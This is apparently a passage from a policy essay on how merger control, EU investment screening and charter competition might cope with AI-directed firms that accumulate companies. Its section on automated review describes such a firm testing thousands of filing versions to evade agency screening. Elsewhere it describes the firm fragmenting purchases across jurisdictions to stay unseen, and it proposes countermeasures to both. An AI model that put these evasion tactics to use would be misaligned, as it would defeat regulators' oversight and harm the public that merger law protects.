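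An AI-directed firm could exploit this better than most companies. Its records would already be electronic, and its software could search them in days. According to Law360's *Legal Teams Turn To AI To Save Time On New Antitrust Regs*, companies were already using generative AI in 2025 to try to prepare merger filings weeks faster. If both the buyer and the target complied within a week of a second request, they could close about 67 days after filing. Officials would have 30 days to read perhaps millions of documents and decide whether to sue.

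The fall in average durations alone doesn't show whether the agencies have become more efficient or are looking less closely. Between fiscal 2024 and 2025, second requests fell from 59 to 41 and enforcement actions from 32 to 18. The 18 actions amounted to 0.9% of eligible deals, the lowest share since 2005, according to American Action Forum's *HSR Report Showed Early Terminations Are (Almost) Back*.

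### Stopping a deal and undoing one

Before 1976, American companies could close a large merger before officials had time to examine it. The agencies then had to sue after the fact, and judges often refused to undo a merger even if it was illegal. The government challenged El Paso Natural Gas's takeover of a competing pipeline company in 1957 and won in the Supreme Court in 1964, but the two businesses did not separate until 1974. Congress passed the HSR Act largely to avoid such cases.

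Undoing a deal is harder than stopping it while both companies still work independently, because it means rebuilding a company whose managers may have left and whose factories may have closed. That company also needs a willing and suitable buyer. In 2020 Facebook bought Giphy, a library of short animations, for a reported $400 million. The CMA eventually ordered a sale, and Shutterstock bought Giphy in 2023 for $53 million. An owner can also resist an order to sell, as the Northern Minerals case showed.

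AI could make a completed merger harder to undo. A human-run buyer may need a year to merge two accounting departments, but an AI-directed firm could move a target's customers and suppliers onto its own systems in a weekend. It could also train its AI on the target's records. A court can order a firm to return a customer list, but removing what a model has learned from the list is much harder. The FTC has made companies delete models trained on improperly obtained data, but those were privacy cases.

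However, a firm that buys unrelated businesses has less reason to combine them. If it keeps a bakery and a printing works as separate companies with separate accounts, it could sell either without much difficulty. The obstacle would be finding a legal ground for a court to order the sale.

Interim orders can keep a later sale possible while officials investigate. They take several forms:

- An American court can forbid a deal to close until it has heard the case. According to Law360's *FTC's Ferguson*, the FTC now brings its merger challenges only in federal court, where it can ask for such an order.
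- The CMA can tell a buyer that has already closed to keep the two businesses apart. It fined Facebook £50.5 million in 2021 for failing to report properly on its compliance with an order of this kind over Giphy.
- CFIUS can suspend a pending deal or impose temporary conditions during its review. It imposed such conditions in two of the cases filed in 2025.

Officials who order businesses to be kept apart assume that different people run them. If the same AI already manages both, officials would have to require a separate copy of the AI for each business, with its own records and credentials, and check that the copies do not exchange information. They would also need to act quickly. On 2 December 2026 the FTC sued to stop Cintas, a uniform supplier, from buying its rival UniFirst. The companies had certified compliance two months earlier, so they had waited longer than the 30 days the law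 requires. An AI-directed firm that had not signed an agreement to delay its purchase would have to wait only the 30 days.

### Faster reviews or longer standstills

The main argument for faster review is that delay can stop good deals. ACT gives the example of Verisk, a data company, which dropped its purchase of the software company AccuLynx in December 2025 because the FTC had not finished its review by the deadline in their contract. ACT argues that small AI companies suffer most, because rivals can overtake their products within months. These small companies may need a larger company's computing power or customers to survive. Of the venture-backed start-ups that earn their investors a return, more than 90% do so through a sale. If buyers expect a long review, investors may put less money into such companies.

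This argument is reasonable, but ACT offers little evidence of how often the problem occurs. AccuLynx, which Verisk had agreed to buy for $2.35 billion, was not a small start-up. Sales of AI companies for less than $133.9 million need no US filing. ACT also lists several acquisitions of AI and data companies that went ahead during what it calls a hostile period for mergers.

NetChoice also has an interest in faster review, since it represents large technology companies including Amazon, Google and Meta. It wants simpler treatment for low-risk deals. Hedger (2026), in *HSR Comments of NetChoice on Docket ID FTC 2026 0298 0001*, opposes adding questions about AI to the standard form and would leave them to second requests or narrower filings. Officials might then not learn that an AI had planned a purchase until they had found another reason to investigate the deal.

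The American Action Forum, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, welcomes the return of early termination, which lets harmless deals close before the 30-day waiting period ends. The agencies granted 29% of requests in fiscal 2025, compared with 73–81% in earlier years. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has promised companies, "I'm not going to hold you up if it's not illegal" (MLex, 2026). Fast clearance is fair to most buyers, but if an AI-directed firm bought 50 large companies in unrelated industries, each deal could look harmless enough for early termination.

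The argument for longer standstills is that an unnecessary month of waiting usually does limited damage, while a harmful merger can be almost impossible to reverse. Congress set the basic 30-day wait when companies kept their records on paper. In its model agreement, the Justice Department asks companies to wait 60 days after compliance, and in the previous version it asked for 90, which suggests that officials find 30 too few.

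A longer waiting period for all deals would mostly delay harmless ones, however, and would not affect purchases that need no filing. Congress could instead require firms that spend more than a certain amount on acquisitions each year to keep every new business separate for six months. The deal could still close and the seller be paid immediately, but the business would keep its own accounts, staff and customer records so that a court could still order its sale. The firm would lose six months of savings from combining operations, though this loss would be small for a buyer of unrelated businesses.

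### Automated review

Merger agencies could also use AI. Software could read each of the 19,440 filings in the tenfold example on the day it arrived, calculate market shares and link the buyer to its earlier purchases. It could also sort the documents from a second request, so that 30 days might be enough for officials to decide whether to sue. This would partly offset the advantage companies would gain if they used AI to comply faster.

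Staffing for follow-up would still limit what the agencies could do. A screening program that flags 95% of the 410 worrying deals and 5% of the rest would produce about 390 correct warnings and 950 false ones, together roughly seven times as many cases as the agencies looked into in 2025. Officials could set the program to flag fewer deals, but it would miss more of the harmful ones. Each lawsuit would also need lawyers, witnesses and a judge, and a company would be entitled to challenge the evidence against it.

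An AI-directed firm could adapt to automated screening by testing thousands of versions of a filing against a program similar to the agency's and submitting the one least likely to raise a warning. If the agency and the firm used the same developer's model, they might also overlook the same risks. Officials could reduce this danger by using several models and having human reviewers check a random sample of unflagged filings.

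Automation would help least with the firm that makes one unreportable purchase a week, because the agencies would receive no filing to analyse. If Congress required large buyers to list their acquisitions, software could check the lists every night at little cost. Officials would then know about the firm's 39 purchases long before an average investigation ended. They would still need legal grounds to object to the purchases as a whole.

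## Choosing lenient jurisdictions

A firm that dislikes one country's laws can incorporate in another, which changes the company law that governs it. It can also choose where to put the funds and holding companies that own its businesses, and where to buy assets. Lawyers can often change a company's place of incorporation or add a holding company within weeks, and an AI could prepare most of the paperwork, but moving a factory is much harder.

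### Why a foreign charter does not move a factory

LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) surveyed company law in eight jurisdictions outside the United States. All but China and Japan offered at least one way for a company to move its registration in and out. Without moving any machines or employees, a company could merge into a new one abroad, convert into a foreign company, or sell its assets to a new company and dissolve. Delaware and Nevada also let a foreign company add a local registration while keeping its original one, so it could later give up whichever became less convenient.

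These moves make little difference to merger control, which depends mainly on the companies' sales and assets. A Cayman Islands company that buys an American bakery chain for $600 million has to file under the HSR Act, just as a Delaware company would. In 2001 the European Commission blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell, although both companies were American and the US Justice Department had approved the deal with conditions. Both companies sold enough in Europe to come under EU law. Investment screening likewise applies in the country where the target is. LoPucki accepts that a government can seize property inside its borders, so in practice the owner has to obey local rules.

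A lenient foreign charter may bring an ownerless firm under CFIUS jurisdiction when a Delaware charter would not, so a firm that wants American assets has reason to look for a lenient US state instead. Where a firm is chartered still matters to officials in every country, because the company law there determines which owners the firm must name and whether a human must take part in running it.

### The Xella case

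The EU's Court of Justice considered a case involving an ownership chain in 2023. Xella Magyarország, a Hungarian maker of concrete building materials, wanted to buy a Hungarian company that ran a gravel, sand and clay quarry. Xella belonged to a German company, which belonged to a Luxembourg company, which belonged indirectly to a Bermuda company owned by an Irish citizen.

Hungary's government blocked the purchase under its screening law, arguing that Bermudian ownership could endanger the regional supply of building materials. The quarry company had 20.77% of its regional market but only 0.52% of the national one, and Xella already bought about 90% of the quarry's output, according to CEE Legal Matters' *ECJ gives its judgment in the Xella case*.

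Hungary lost on two points, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-106/22* (2023). First, the EU's 2019 screening regulation covered only investments by companies from outside the EU, and Xella was an EU company, regardless of who controlled it. The regulation did make an exception for circumvention, which Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Check out my gravel pit* (2023) describes as exceptional. Second, Hungary's veto restricted freedom of establishment, the right of EU companies to do business in other member states. A government can justify such a restriction only by a serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. The Court had accepted the supply of petroleum, telecommunications and energy as such interests, but it did not accept the supply of gravel.

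From January 2028, the EU's new regulation will close much of this gap by covering purchases by EU companies that a foreign investor controls. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Foreign Investment Screening Regulation* (2026) calls this the "Xella fix". The Bermuda company would probably now count as a foreign investor, even though it ultimately belongs to an Irish citizen. The change is smaller than it sounds because most member states already screened such purchases, according to Mondaq's *Harmonised but not uniform*.

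Hungary might lose again even under the new rules, because the European Union's regulation still requires a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest before a state restricts a purchase. If an AI-directed firm bought quarries, bakeries and car washes through a Bermuda company, some authorities would therefore have the power to review the purchases but no grounds to block them.

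A firm with no human owner could also avoid the new rule by keeping every company in its ownership chain inside the EU, provided no foreign operator controlled the firm by contract. For example, if two Irish companies owned each other, the chain would never reach a foreign investor. A member state that reviewed the firm under a broader national law would then have to satisfy the test that Hungary failed.

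The regulation covers some changes made after a purchase. It exempts reorganisations within a corporate group unless they introduce a new legal entity from a non-EU country that was not already in the ownership chain. Inserting a new Cayman holding company above a German chip maker, for example, would not be exempt. It is less clear whether the exemption would apply if an existing holding company converted from a Bermuda company into a Cayman one, since the law of both places might treat it as the same entity.

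### Layered funds and gateway countries

An investment fund can add several layers of ownership without intending to hide anything. Suppose an AI operator manages a Cayman fund, which owns a Luxembourg holding company, which owns a separate buying company in each European country. The fund's investors may come from thirty countries and want a structure that keeps them from being taxed twice. A German official who reviews one purchase sees the German buyer and the companies above it, but may learn little about the investors or the operator's other funds.

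Under the new EU regulation, the reviewing state can demand information from anyone in the chain of control, normally within 15 days. It can also ask another member state to collect information in that state's territory. A Cayman administrator may still not answer. But if the purchase needs advance approval, the missing information also delays the buyer, because the 45-day initial review starts only once the filing is complete.

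If nobody files, officials have limited time to find the deal. If the purchase needed approval, member states must be able to review it for at least 24 months after it closes. For purchases that did not need approval, the minimum is 15 months and the maximum is five years. In the Northern Minerals case, about 32 months passed between Real International's first purchase in September 2023 and the Australian order against it. A member state that adopted only the minimum periods would have been too late to review that purchase.

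A buyer can also start in a country with weak screening. According to the regulation's preamble, some investors used member states without a screening law as a "gateway" to the rest of the EU. Wolters Kluwer reports that in mid-2025 Croatia and Cyprus still had no such law, and Bulgaria had one but no system for applying it. By April 2026 all 27 member states had a screening law in force, according to Weil's *Tighter borders, higher stakes* (2026).

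National rules still differ because each state sets its own shareholding thresholds and decides which transport, energy and digital companies are critical. Many authorities also have little experience. An AI-directed firm could check every possible target against all 27 sets of rules and buy a given kind of company in the country that required the least approval. This would help less if the firm wanted a particular German factory.

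### Assets that can leave

Some assets have no fixed location. A firm can hold digital currency through a password-like key that it copies to computers in several countries. It can rent computing in Virginia one day and in Ireland the next. LoPucki points out that the AI itself can have copies in both places. Merger law would not stop most of this activity even within one country, because buying currency or renting a computer does not normally count as buying a business.

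Intellectual property is only partly mobile. A Bermuda company can own an American patent, but the patent exists under American law, so an American court can cancel it or refuse to enforce it. Trade secrets and the files that make up an AI model are easier to move. A firm could keep them abroad and charge its own factories a licence fee for using them.

Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, models what such fees could do to a country that uses foreign-owned AI. The robots are in the country, where the government can tax them, but the AI's intellectual property belongs to someone abroad, who collects a fee worth about an eighth of the country's output. In this version of the model, foreign owners gradually acquire about 70% of the country's capital. If the fee grows with automation, they come close to owning all of it. Wossnig stresses that the results depend on the model's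 assumptions. The study is about tax, so it supports a point about merger control only by analogy.

The analogy still shows how a firm can earn money from assets outside a government's reach and spend it on assets within reach. Local law would cover the later purchases of shops and factories, but not the licence fees that paid for them. Wossnig finds that ordinary corporate taxes and taxes on robots or computing largely miss this income, while a tax on revenue earned in the country or on fees sent abroad can capture it. Officials who want early warning of accumulation could also monitor large licence payments between companies with the same AI operator.

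A firm also has to go through ordinary institutions to buy physical property with digital wealth. To buy a warehouse, a firm with $2 billion in digital currency needs a seller who will accept payment and an official who will record the new owner. The host country can attach conditions to the sale or the registration, even if it cannot find the computer that holds the currency.

### Competition to charter AI-run companies

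American states have competed for incorporations since the late nineteenth century. New Jersey let corporations own shares in other corporations when most states did not, and large industrial groups, including Standard Oil, moved there. New Jersey tightened its law in 1913, and many companies then chose Delaware, which had adopted rules similar to New Jersey's earlier ones and kept them. States that attract incorporations gain fees and work for local lawyers, while much of any harm from lenient rules may fall on people elsewhere.

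Scholars disagree about the effects of competition between states to attract companies. William Cary argued in 1974 that it was a race to the bottom, in which states favoured managers over shareholders. Roberta Romano replied in 1993 that states also had to please investors, who pay less for shares in a company with bad rules. LoPucki calls it a race to no meaningful regulation, because companies prefer states that require little of them, and the rules also affect outsiders who never agreed to them.

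Romano's argument is least reassuring about a firm without owners. Such a firm has no shareholders who might be put off by a lenient charter, and it could grow from its own profits without selling shares. Banks and suppliers might still demand a charter from a reputable jurisdiction, but they care mainly about getting paid, and the firm could pay them while steadily accumulating assets.

US states still compete to attract companies. *Who Will Control AI?* (Renta, 2025) describes how Delaware gave company insiders more protection from lawsuits after Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg threatened to move their companies elsewhere. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz moved to Nevada anyway, and Texas made it harder for small shareholders to sue. Renta writes for Americans for Financial Reform, a group that campaigns for stricter rules. The examples concern disputes between insiders and shareholders,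 not AI.

Jurisdictions appear to be competing in a similar way over automated companies. By 2021 several US states had changed their laws to accommodate businesses run entirely by computer code, according to *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021). Argentina's President Milei promised AI companies "the most attractive legal and fiscal environment", Futurism reports. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue for Delaware's proposal by warning that this activity will move offshore unless a US jurisdiction carefully accommodates it. But Argentina's government withdrew the fully autonomous version of its plan after opposition, so voters and legislators can still limit what a government offers.

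A lenient charter does not exempt a company from other governments' competition laws. In 1901 investors formed Northern Securities in New Jersey to hold the shares of two competing railways. The company argued that its charter allowed it to own the shares, but in 1904 the Supreme Court ruled that a state charter could not override federal antitrust law. An AI-directed firm with a lenient charter would likewise still be subject to merger control, though the charter could make it harder to find the people or systems behind the firm.

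### Recognising AI-run companies or refusing them

The main argument for legally recognizing AI-run firms is that it gives courts a known company with assets they can reach. In *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Office of the President of Argentina, 2026), Milei adds that this matters more if AI-run firms are riskier than human-run ones. He also expects AI to lower the cost of starting a business, which could produce many small firms instead of a few giants.

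Critics doubt that an AI should have this status. Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop, according to The Next Web. Recognition also does little about agents whose creators never register them. Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026) gives the examples of creators who die, disappear, or are in a country such as North Korea, beyond the reach of ordinary law.

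Milei's argument about assets is sound as long as a court can reach them, but it is weaker as an answer to accumulation. A registered firm with $50 billion of property can pay its debts and obey every court order while it keeps growing, and many small companies could still share one operator.

A host country does not have to accept every company chartered elsewhere. LoPucki notes that US states may exclude outside companies if this does not interfere with interstate commerce, though in practice they require little more than registration, a local agent and a fee. Under the "real seat" doctrine, several European countries require a company headquartered in their territory to incorporate there, and may treat it as unincorporated if it does not.

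EU law limits a member state's power to refuse companies formed in another member state. In the *Centros* case of 1999, a couple living in Denmark had formed a company in Britain, then an EU member, to avoid Denmark's minimum capital requirement. The company did no business in Britain, but the Court of Justice held that Denmark still had to register its Danish branch. If one EU country chartered ownerless AI-run companies, they might therefore be able to operate throughout the Union, unless other states could show a strong public reason to refuse them or the EU legislated.

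Refusing recognition outright would also harm creditors. If a German court treated an ownerless company as nonexistent, a flour supplier with an unpaid bill might have nobody to sue. A better approach would let the company trade and be sued, but require it to name its AI operator and list its main holdings before it could buy land or another company. The host country could enforce this through its land and company registers, regardless of the law where the company was chartered.

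### What authorities can tell each other

Confidentiality protects companies, whose merger filings reveal trade secrets and unannounced plans. The HSR Act forbids the US agencies to make filings public, except in legal proceedings. The agencies need the companies' consent to share filings with foreign authorities, and in 1985 two federal appeals courts held that the agencies could not share them with state attorneys general either. The European Commission also needs a company's consent to share that company's confidential information with the US agencies.

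Companies in large international mergers often consent to authorities sharing their confidential information because they want the authorities to agree on a remedy. An AI-directed firm that made separate purchases in twenty countries would have less reason to consent, since none of its deals would depend on a decision in another country and sharing would help officials see the whole pattern of purchases.

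Screening authorities can share more information. Since 2018 US law has allowed CFIUS to give information to allied governments when national security requires it. Laurent Bougard, a lawyer at Freshfields, told the Chinese business news outlet Yicai in July 2026 that when an investor files in one EU country, authorities elsewhere often hear of it and ask why the investor did not file with them. But under the new EU regulation, officials may use the information they receive only for the purpose it was provided for, unless the original source agrees to another use. A screening authority therefore could not simply pass a buyer's file to merger officials.

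Suppose an AI-directed firm makes 400 purchases of $100 million each, twenty in each of twenty countries. It then has $40 billion of assets, with $2 billion, or 5%, in each country. If only five purchases in each country require a filing, officials there know of $500 million, or 1.25% of the total. Each authority might conclude, correctly for its own country, that the firm is a modest investor. American law would usually not require a filing for the purchases outside the United States, since it exempts most purchases of foreign companies with few American sales or assets.

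### Common registers and shared filings

By July 2027 the European Commission must set up a secure database of screened investments, with names, registration numbers and outcomes going back to October 2020. Wolters Kluwer expects it to reduce forum-shopping, in which investors look for the most lenient authority. But the database will cover only investments that a member state has notified to the others. States must notify certain risky cases, such as purchases by investors under foreign government control, and some that go to an in-depth investigation. An AI-directed firm whose small purchases all passed the first stage of screening might not appear in it.

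The regulation also asks investors to try to file on the same day in every country that reviews a deal. This helps officials coordinate on one purchase that affects several countries, but not on twenty separate purchases by the same buyer. The European Parliament wanted a single EU portal for all filings. Under the final text, the Commission will build one only if at least nine member states request it, and only states that choose to join will use it.

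A single portal would give officials a much better record of each buyer, but it would omit deals that nobody had to file. It would also put sensitive information from many countries in one place, where a leak or hack could do more damage. According to Wolters Kluwer, the Commission plans a mechanism to monitor cumulative investment risks. This may be more useful than a portal for detecting gradual accumulation if it covers ordinary purchases as well as security risks.

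Another possibility is a common register of companies and their owners. Financial regulators already use the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that distinguishes companies with similar names and can link them to their parent companies. The code does not identify an AI operator that owns no shares. A register of human owners also raises privacy concerns. In 2022 the Court of Justice struck down an EU rule that gave the general public access to such registers, though authorities kept their access.

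LoPucki also points out that companies in several countries can own each other in a circle. If part of the circle runs through countries that do not record owners, pooling the other countries' records will not reveal it. LoPucki concludes that rules to discover or control such companies would fail until nearly all jurisdictions adopted them.

That conclusion is too pessimistic for the narrower task of tracking what a firm buys, because the countries where the assets are can require the information themselves, without the Cayman Islands' cooperation. The United States and the European Union together produce over 40% of the world's output, so even an agreement limited to the two would cover much of what an AI-directed firm might want to buy.

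If two jurisdictions required large buyers to list their purchases, naming the AI operator and the country for each one, they could exchange the lists. Officials could then add up purchases by operator as well as by owner. The lists would contain far fewer secrets than merger filings, but both jurisdictions would still have to change their confidentiality rules to share them. A false entry could conceal the operator, so officials would need to check a sample against contracts and payment records. Governments might also misuse the lists to protect local companies from foreign competitors, which is a reason to limit who can see them and to record every search.
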